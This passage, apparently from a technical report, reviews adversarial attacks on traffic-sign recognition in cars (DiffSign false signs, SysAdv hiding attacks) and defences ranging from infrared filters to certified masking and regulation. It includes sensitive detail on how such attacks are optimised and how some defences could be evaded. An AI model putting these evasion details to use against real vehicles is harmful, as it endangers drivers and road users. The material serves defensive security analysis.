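In November 2025, a team that included two of the researchers from the car-park tests reported a much higher success rate with an appearing attack. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the attack, which they call DiffSign, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. It uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from a written description.

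The attacker describes a sign but replaces its wording or number with something else, such as a ghost or a robot. The program generates a picture from this description, runs a surrogate model, YOLOv5, on it, and adjusts the picture to reduce two losses. The first falls as YOLOv5's confidence that the picture shows the chosen sign rises. The second falls as the picture more closely matches the replacement part of the description, which makes the program less likely to write "STOP" on it. The result keeps some of a sign's shape and colour but is meant to look like graffiti or a logo.

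This exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise stop signs. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from generated stop signs, only 19% of people still recognised them as stop signs, while the detector did so in 82% of images. Removing the shape instead lowered the detector's rate to 62%, and removing the colour lowered it to 69%.

The team tested two commercial systems from different brands. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a children-crossing sign. The researchers placed posters directly ahead of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement. Someone in the back seat watched the displays, and the team made sure the car no longer retained the false sign before each new run. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

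This is compatible with the 6.67% from the car-park tests, because the attackers had opposite goals. If an attack works 30% of the time at each of five independent chances, it hides an object all five times on 0.2% of drives, but makes one appear at least once on 83%.

Memory may not explain the whole difference. DiffSign used a new method, and its posters filled the whole surface with the attacker's design, while the stickers had to overcome a real sign that was still partly visible. The cars and signs also differed. Ma and colleagues did not try the older appearing attacks on the same two cars, so nobody knows whether those would have worked as well.

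The sample also included only two systems and two types of sign. The pictures were more conspicuous than intended. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, and only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life. Still, the result confirms on production systems what Sitawarin's team had found with altered logos.

### From a label to the brakes

A car can detect a sign wrongly in many frames and still drive correctly, because other software sits between the detector and the brakes. Two years before the car-park tests, Wang, Luo and colleagues used simulation to examine that software in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, presented at the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision.

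Object tracking is the first obstacle for an attacker. The tracker starts to follow an object after the system has detected it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after several consecutive misses. Baidu's Apollo, for example, requires four detections to start and six misses to stop. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance that six consecutive frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. If it hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance is 53%. A tracker that required 40 consecutive misses would be much harder to defeat, because even at the 90% rate the chance would be only 1.5%.

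The timing also matters, because a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop when braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared. If an attack hides the sign until the car is that close, it succeeds even if the detector finds the sign immediately afterwards. Hiding the sign only within those 15 metres is too late, because the car has already begun to brake.

Wang and colleagues printed five altered stop signs from earlier studies, all made with white-box attacks, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often the detector each attack targeted missed the sign at each distance, then made a simulated car miss it at the same rates. The car used a standard tracker, Apollo's route planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

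The five attacks had an average success rate of about 45% on the detectors, and the best reached 71.2%. None made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. One attack on YOLOv3 shows why. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, just before a car at 30 mph had to brake, the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames.

The 71.2% figure deserves less weight than it seems to. It averages nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector, YOLOv2, never found even an ordinary stop sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack worked only at closer range, where it made no difference to a car that had already seen the sign. Part of the gap between the results on the detector and on the car therefore comes from how the researchers measured success on the detector.

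They then designed an improved attack, SysAdv, with two changes to the way an attacker samples views. Earlier attacks gave equal weight to every size of sign in the image, but as a car approaches, a sign appears small in the camera image for much longer than it appears large. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide grows from 30 to 60 pixels while the car covers 25 metres, and from 120 to 150 pixels in only 2.5 metres. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², where s is the size in pixels, so SysAdv samples sizes in that proportion. It also excludes distances too short for the car to stop and those at which the detector would rarely find the sign.

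The table shows how often the simulated car ran the stop sign. It includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| The same, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| The same, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
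| The same, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| The same, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average increase is about 70 percentage points. Faster cars were easier to fool because they have to start braking farther from the sign, where it looks small and is easier to hide. The 10% result also needed an extra penalty to make the pattern smoother.

Even the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the tracker, when the researchers made the car brake more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared. Braking that gently from 35 mph takes about 36 metres instead of 20, so the car has to detect the sign much earlier. In a similar simulation with patterned T-shirts that hide pedestrians from a detector, the original attack led to a collision in about 47% of runs on average. An attack's failure in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless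 in another.

The simulated car had no spatial memorization, and all of these attacks used the detector's weights. Nobody has tried SysAdv on a production car.

Timing also limits appearing attacks. In a separate simulation, Ma and colleagues found that a false stop sign made with DiffSign caused the car to stop in all ten runs, while the older appearing attacks never did. The car recognised the older patterns only at short range, too late to stop before reaching the poster, though a single late detection can still put a false sign on the dashboard.

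### A wrong display and a wrong manoeuvre

In these tests on production cars, only McAfee recorded a change in how a car moved. Morgulis and colleagues read the system's output from the car's network, and both 2025 studies relied on what the car displayed.

In a car that only displays signs, the driver can still look at the road. A hidden 25 mph sign removes a reminder, and a false limit may distract or mislead the driver, but neither directly changes the car's speed. The risk is greater when software sets the speed from the reading, as the cruise control did in the 2016 Teslas. Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision. Their car tests did not measure braking, and their simulation covered only stop signs.

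Even the McAfee test shows only limited control. It involved one generation of camera, and the driver, who had switched on cruise control, could have braked. None of these tests included a driverless car, which would have no one to correct the error.

None of these studies or news reports documents a malicious attack of this kind on a public road. Wang and colleagues kept their altered signs out of sight of nearby roads, and Morgulis and colleagues worked on a test track. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a driver who saw a wrong speed limit on the dashboard would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

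## Defences at each stage

A carmaker can defend against an altered sign at the camera, at the hand-over to the classifier, in the classifier or after the classifier outputs a label. Each defence works against some attacks but not others, and most reduce accuracy, take extra time or cost money. A fair test needs an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Few of the tests described here included one, so most of the results are better than a carmaker should expect against a determined attacker.

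### At the camera

A near-infrared cut-off filter sits in front of the image sensor and blocks near-infrared light. Kühr and colleagues pointed the same model of sensor at their spinning infrared display with and without a filter. Both of their main classifiers mislabelled every image without the filter, but labelled every image correctly with it, at an average confidence of about 93%. An attacker who knows about the filter gains little, because the infrared light never reaches the sensor. Zimmer and colleagues accept that a filter would also remove the pattern from their infrared lamp.

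They still consider infrared filters impractical. Cameras use near-infrared light to see at night and to pick out lane markings, and some suppliers keep their cameras sensitive to it for that reason. Filters also add to the cost of every camera and may not be feasible to fit to cars already on the road. Zimmer and colleagues tried putting an infrared film on the sign instead, but the film made the sign harder to recognise in ordinary light.

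An infrared-blocking filter also doesn't stop attacks that use visible light. When Kühr and colleagues replaced the infrared lights with coloured ones, blue, cyan and magenta discs caused errors on a stop sign in every frame at all four distances, from 5 to 20 metres. People can see these discs, so the attack is less covert.

Changing the exposure time helps against one light attack but makes another easier. A short exposure records only a fragment of a spinning display's pattern but keeps the rolling-shutter stripes sharp. A long exposure blurs the stripes but records more of the pattern. Varying the exposure unpredictably might hinder both attacks, though short exposures at night would also make ordinary signs dark and noisy.

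### Checking the crop before trusting it

The next opportunity to stop an attack comes when the detector passes a crop to the classifier. Softmax confidence is a poor test of whether the crop shows a sign. A simple alternative is to add up the powers of *e* that softmax computes and take the logarithm of the total. The stop sign with logits of 4, 2 and 1 scores 4.17. An unfamiliar crop with logits of −6, −8 and −9 gets the same softmax percentages but scores −5.83. The round logo with logits of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 scores 1.75, so a threshold of 3 would reject both the logo and the unfamiliar crop.

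An attacker can get past this check by raising the logit for the chosen label. Raising the logo's "speed limit 45" logit to 6.0 gives the logo a score of 6.01, higher than the real stop sign's. The check therefore removes ordinary false alarms more reliably than deliberate ones.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested several defences against the false signs they had made with a text-to-image model. Most stopped some of the attacks when set to high strength. ContraNet, which checks for a conflict between an image's meaning and the features behind its label, caught the false signs without text but missed those with text. NAPGuard, which detects adversarial patches, seemed to protect least, perhaps because the false signs looked natural. But the system still detected 97% of genuine signs with NAPGuard running.

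Other checks look for traces of one attack. Zimmer and colleagues noticed that their infrared squares add many shapes and edges to a sign. Their defence uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that divides an image into regions, and rejects the image if the network finds too many regions. On photographs from fixed positions, 2.05% of attacks passed the check, and it rejected no genuine signs. On images from a moving car, 25.3% of attacks passed, and it rejected 3.4% of genuine signs.

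These figures are probably optimistic. Zimmer and colleagues chose the threshold on the same image sets they used to measure the result, and they needed a threshold of 22 regions for the fixed camera but 9 for the moving one. They report no test against an attacker who uses fewer, larger squares to keep the count down.

Kühr and colleagues wrote a program to detect attacks from their own display. Their sensor records strong infrared light as a white, saturated area with a magenta fringe, so the program looks for saturated areas surrounded by more bright red and blue pixels than green ones. It detected between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, and wrongly flagged two of about 27,000 ordinary images. Each type of sensor needs its own rule. An attacker might avoid detection by dimming the lights until no area saturates, but this would weaken the attack.

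False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose one sign image in 10,000 shows an attack. At the rates measured from the moving car, the shape count would raise about 450 false alarms for every real one, and the colour check would raise roughly one. If every alarm made the car ignore the sign or ask the driver to take over, the shape count would be unusable on its own, even though it catches about three quarters of the attacks.

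### Blurring and varying the crop

The system can also alter a crop, rather than reject it, to try to break the perturbation. Zimmer and colleagues tried median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It cut the success rate of their infrared attack on image files from 95.16% to 61.77%, while a version that draws on a larger region cut it only to 67.72%. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs fell by two to three percentage points.

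The system can also vary the crop. Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022), in *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, took eight randomly positioned crops, each 280 pixels across, from each 299-pixel image. They enlarged the crops to the original size and combined the classifier's labels by vote. They tested this on 18 types of American sign, both alone and as part of the hybrid method described below. The table shows the share of images labelled correctly.

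| Attack on the image file | No defence | Random crops | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Sign method | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| Iterated sign method (projected gradient descent) | 8% | 58% | 87% |
| Iterated method with momentum | 10% | 53% | 87% |
| Carlini and Wagner's search for a small change | 13% | 89% | 89% |

Random crops worked best against the last attack, probably because a search for the smallest harmful change leaves the label only barely wrong, so a slight shift can correct it. Random cropping should help much less against a printed sign, because an attacker who uses expectation over transformation already averages over shifted crops. The 2017 stickers survived cropping that was partly random. The attacks in the table did not account for cropping.

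### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights so that small changes to the input matter less. At each step, the training program attacks the current classifier, then adjusts the weights to label the attacked images correctly:

min_w E_(x, y) [ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) J(x + δ, y; w) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss J most without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The outer part finds the weights w that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the training images x and their labels y. The inner search usually takes several gradient steps, so training needs several times as much computation as usual, but running the finished classifier needs no more.

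The linear classifier with 1,024 pixels had a margin of 2.0 for "stop", and an attacker who moved every pixel by 0.2 lowered it to −0.048. Suppose a second classifier uses only 512 of those pixels, with weights of the same size (0.01), and has a margin of 1.5 on the same image. The same attack can lower that margin by only 0.2 × 512 × 0.01 = 1.024, to 0.476, so the label stays "stop". Ordinary training would favour the first classifier because of its larger margin, while adversarial training would favour the second, even though it is less confident on clean images.

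Adversarial training protects best against the kind of attack included in the training. Training on images made with the sign method helped less against altered logos than against altered signs. Attacks with infrared light resemble the training images even less. Zimmer and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the success rate of their attack from 95.16% to 62.89%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary signs. They computed the patterns on the undefended classifier and then tested them on the defended one, so an attacker who could query the defended classifier would probably do better.

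Training against patches also has to cover many positions, because a patch can go almost anywhere. *IPG* (2025) describes a way to generate more varied patches for training, but still calls comprehensive protection against patches an elusive goal.

### Several networks and a text reader

The hybrid method in the table combines random crops with a second network, ResNet-152, and a program that reads text. First, the Inception-V3 network labels the sign, and the text reader looks for words such as "STOP". If it finds a known word, the system accepts the sign that goes with that word, even if Inception-V3 gave a different label. If it finds none, Inception-V3 labels eight random crops, ResNet-152 labels ten, and the system uses the most common of the 18 labels.

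An ensemble of this kind makes an attack harder because one perturbation has to fool most of its members. The gain over random crops alone was 29 and 34 percentage points for the two iterated attacks, but it was uneven across signs. Under projected gradient descent, the system recognised 97% of stop signs, which carry a word, but only 64% of roundabout signs, most of which do not. Only 49% of the signs it labelled "pedestrian crossing" were pedestrian crossing signs.

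Khan and colleagues call their test white-box, but they computed every attack on Inception-V3 alone. An attacker who knew of the defence could compute one perturbation on both networks and average it over random crops. The text reader also gives an attacker a new target. Because a word overrides the network's label, an attacker might only need to write "STOP" on a board that the detector boxes to create a false stop sign.

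The method is also slow. If each crop took 20 milliseconds, as it does with Edge-TSR, 18 labels would take 360 milliseconds per sign, not counting the text reader, and ResNet-152 is a larger network than Edge-TSR's. Khan and colleagues argue that a car's computer could keep up, but they did not time the method in a vehicle. They base their argument on the rated speeds of two processors, which are measured in different kinds of operation.

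### A certificate worked through

Certified defences come with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the label, wherever the patch is placed. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows the weights and the defence, a guarantee that no other defence discussed here provides.

The best-known example, PatchCleanser (2022), covers parts of the image with blank masks. If the attacker's patch is at most 4 by 4 pixels, a 12-by-12 mask hides all of it whenever the patch's centre lies in the mask's middle 8 by 8 pixels. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of masks needed in each direction as the width of the image divided by the width of this middle region, rounded up. For the 32-by-32 crop, that is 32 / 8 = 4, so 16 masks cover every possible patch position.

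To certify an ordinary image of a stop sign, the program applies each of the 16 masks alone and each of the 120 pairs of masks together, making 136 masked copies. It certifies the image if the classifier labels every copy "stop".

Suppose an attacker adds a patch that makes the classifier report "speed limit 45". The defence tries each of the 16 masks. If a mask changes the label, the defence adds each of the other masks to it in turn. It accepts the new label only if none of these second masks changes it. If no new label passes, it keeps the original.

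- Mask A covers the patch completely. The masked crop is then identical to the masked clean image, so the label is "stop". Adding any second mask gives one of the 136 copies already checked, so the label remains "stop" and the defence accepts it.
- Mask B misses the patch but happens to change the label to "yield". Adding mask A hides the patch and turns the label back to "stop", so the defence rejects "yield".

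The same reasoning works for any patch of that size. In the notation of Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, the condition is

f(x ⊙ M₁ ⊙ M₂) = y₀ for all masks M₁ and M₂

where f is the classifier, x the clean image, y₀ the correct label and ⊙ the operation of applying a mask.

This method is poorly suited to traffic signs. The sign in the earlier example would be about 23 pixels wide in the classifier's input, so one 12-pixel mask could hide the first digit of a speed limit. The remaining "0" could belong to 30, 50 or 80, so the classifier's answers would differ and the image would get no certificate. Zimmer and colleagues raise this objection and add that a mask has to be larger than the attacker's patch, whereas their infrared pattern covers the whole sign. On a sign 75 centimetres wide, a 4-pixel patch corresponds to a single sticker about 13 centimetres across. The guarantee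 would not cover the 2017 stickers, which were in several places. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) identifies these assumptions about the size and number of patches as the main limit of certified defences in general.

Running time is another problem, since labelling 136 copies at 20 milliseconds each takes 2.7 seconds. CertMask avoids the second round by arranging the masks so that each patch position falls under several of them. Covering each position twice takes 32 copies in this example, or 0.64 seconds. On general photographs, CertMask certified up to 13.4% more images than PatchCleanser while keeping nearly the same accuracy on unaltered ones. Lyu and colleagues did not test it on traffic signs.

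A laboratory certificate also may not help a car on the road, because engineers certify clean test images, while the camera may deliver an image that already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues proved that the older masking methods can never certify a patched image whose label has changed, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label and breaks the agreement that certification requires. The car might recover the correct label but be unable to tell that it was guaranteed. MRCert, published in October 2026, can certify such images by checking three or four masks at once. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on patched images, with patches 16 pixels wide. The extra masks hide more of the image and multiply the number of masked copies, so the objections about signs and time apply more strongly to MRCert.

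A weaker guarantee is that the defence will detect a patch, without recovering the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this guarantee to images that earlier methods could not cover, including some that the classifier gets wrong. A warning may be enough for a car if another source can supply the speed limit.

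### Using one part to check another

A pipeline with two networks could use each to check the other. DetectorGuard, which Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal introduced in 2021, does this for hiding attacks. Alongside the ordinary detector, it runs a patch-resistant classifier over small windows of the image and marks where there seems to be an object. If the classifier marks a place where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't identify the hidden object, and the method doesn't help when the detector finds a sign but the classifier mislabels it.

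Later work tried to recover the object as well. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists ObjectSeeker (2023), a certified defence that runs the detector on partly masked copies of the image and pools the boxes. If one copy hides the patch and leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can find the object again. Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker doesn't require the patch's size to choose its masks. It defends against attacks that hide objects, but pooling boxes from many copies gives a false sign more chances to be reported, which may help an attacker who wants a sign to appear.

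Comparing the label with the sign's shape, colour and text is the more useful check for a wrong label. In *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023) extracted these features with standard image-processing tools and had a program learn a logical rule from a few examples. The rule recognised every altered stop sign in their test, including those with the 2017 stickers.

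The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the program learned to use only one of the features. Its rule calls something a stop sign if it carries a word that closely matches "stop", and ignores the red colour and octagonal shape. A word can match by sharing at least three letters with "stop", as "shop" does. The rule was never tried on a shopfront, because all the other images were traffic signs, and Chaghazardi and colleagues tested it only on attacks designed to fool neural networks. A rule that also required an octagon would be harder to trick, though a hand-made octagonal sign would still pass.

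### Time, maps and other sensors

After classifying an object, the system can compare the label with those from earlier frames. This works against attacks that succeed only from some angles or distances, because the label changes between frames. It fails when the attack works consistently. In one video Zimmer and colleagues took from a moving car, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in all but one of 163 frames. Some consistency checks also track how objects move and interact, which helps with pedestrians and cars but less with signs, because signs stand still and look much alike.

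The number of readings a car needs before it accepts a sign also affects how well hiding attacks work relative to appearing attacks. Suppose a car that remembers signs has five independent chances to read one, and at each chance a hiding attack works 80% of the time and an appearing attack 20%.

| Readings needed | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 67% |
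| Two | 74% | 26% |

If the car accepts a sign after one reading, its memory protects it well against hiding but badly against false signs. Requiring two readings reverses this. No setting is best against both, so a carmaker has to decide which mistake is worse for each type of sign. On a quiet street, missing a stop sign may be more dangerous than stopping for a false one, but not on a motorway.

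Comparing the camera's reading with a map of speed limits can expose a false limit, but the two can also disagree without an attack. Maps are often missing or out of date for new roads and construction zones. Suppose the map gives 80 km/h and the camera reads 20. If the car always follows the map, it will ignore a genuine temporary limit at roadworks. If it always follows the lower limit, an attacker can slow it down with a false sign. Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car in this situation would probably brake. The comparison also depends on knowing the car's location, so a false GPS position can defeat it.

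Lidar and radar add little here because, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out, they can't read a sign. But they can show whether a flat object of a certain size stands beside the road, which might reveal that a sign is only printed on the back of a lorry.

### Keeping the weights secret

Carmakers already keep their classifiers secret, and this takes away the attacker's most direct tool, the exact gradient. It leaves surrogates and queries.

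Losing access to the gradient may hinder the attacker little. Zimmer and colleagues compared their search, which uses only the model's output scores, with an infrared method that uses gradients. On German signs, their search succeeded in 95.07% of cases, with an average of 68 queries, and the gradient method succeeded in 74.6%. The comparison shows that an attacker without gradients can succeed with few queries. It doesn't show that queries are better than gradients, because the two methods also differ in the patterns they can produce, and the team adapted the gradient method to the task themselves. For the road tests, each pattern took about four minutes to compute, and the attacker has to compute it only once.

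An attacker using a surrogate network needs no contact with the car, but this method is less dependable. Nearly every pattern failed in the car-park tests, which suggests that lacking the carmaker's own network is a real obstacle to hiding attacks. The false signs that fooled two commercial systems were also designed on a surrogate, so keeping the carmaker's network secret did not prevent those attacks.

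Secrecy is also hard to restore once lost. All cars of the same model may run the same network, in which case anyone who extracts it from one car can design attacks for all of them until the manufacturer retrains and updates it. Making a new random choice for each image, such as where to crop it, avoids this weakness because knowing the method doesn't reveal the next choice. However, an attacker can still design an attack that works on average across the possible choices.

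### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for new vehicles in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer must have an approved system for managing cyber risks, and must assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type before it can be approved. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors but does not mention inputs designed to mislead a learned model, although the general duty to assess risks is broad enough to cover them.

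ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and is not itself a law. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by faults in AI components or by outputs that aren't good enough. Its scope statement does not mention deliberately manipulated inputs.

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144. The system must alert the driver when the car exceeds the limit, using cameras, map data or both, and the driver must be able to override it or switch it off. The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958, include tests of how well the system identifies real speed limits, but no test with signs altered to mislead a learned model.
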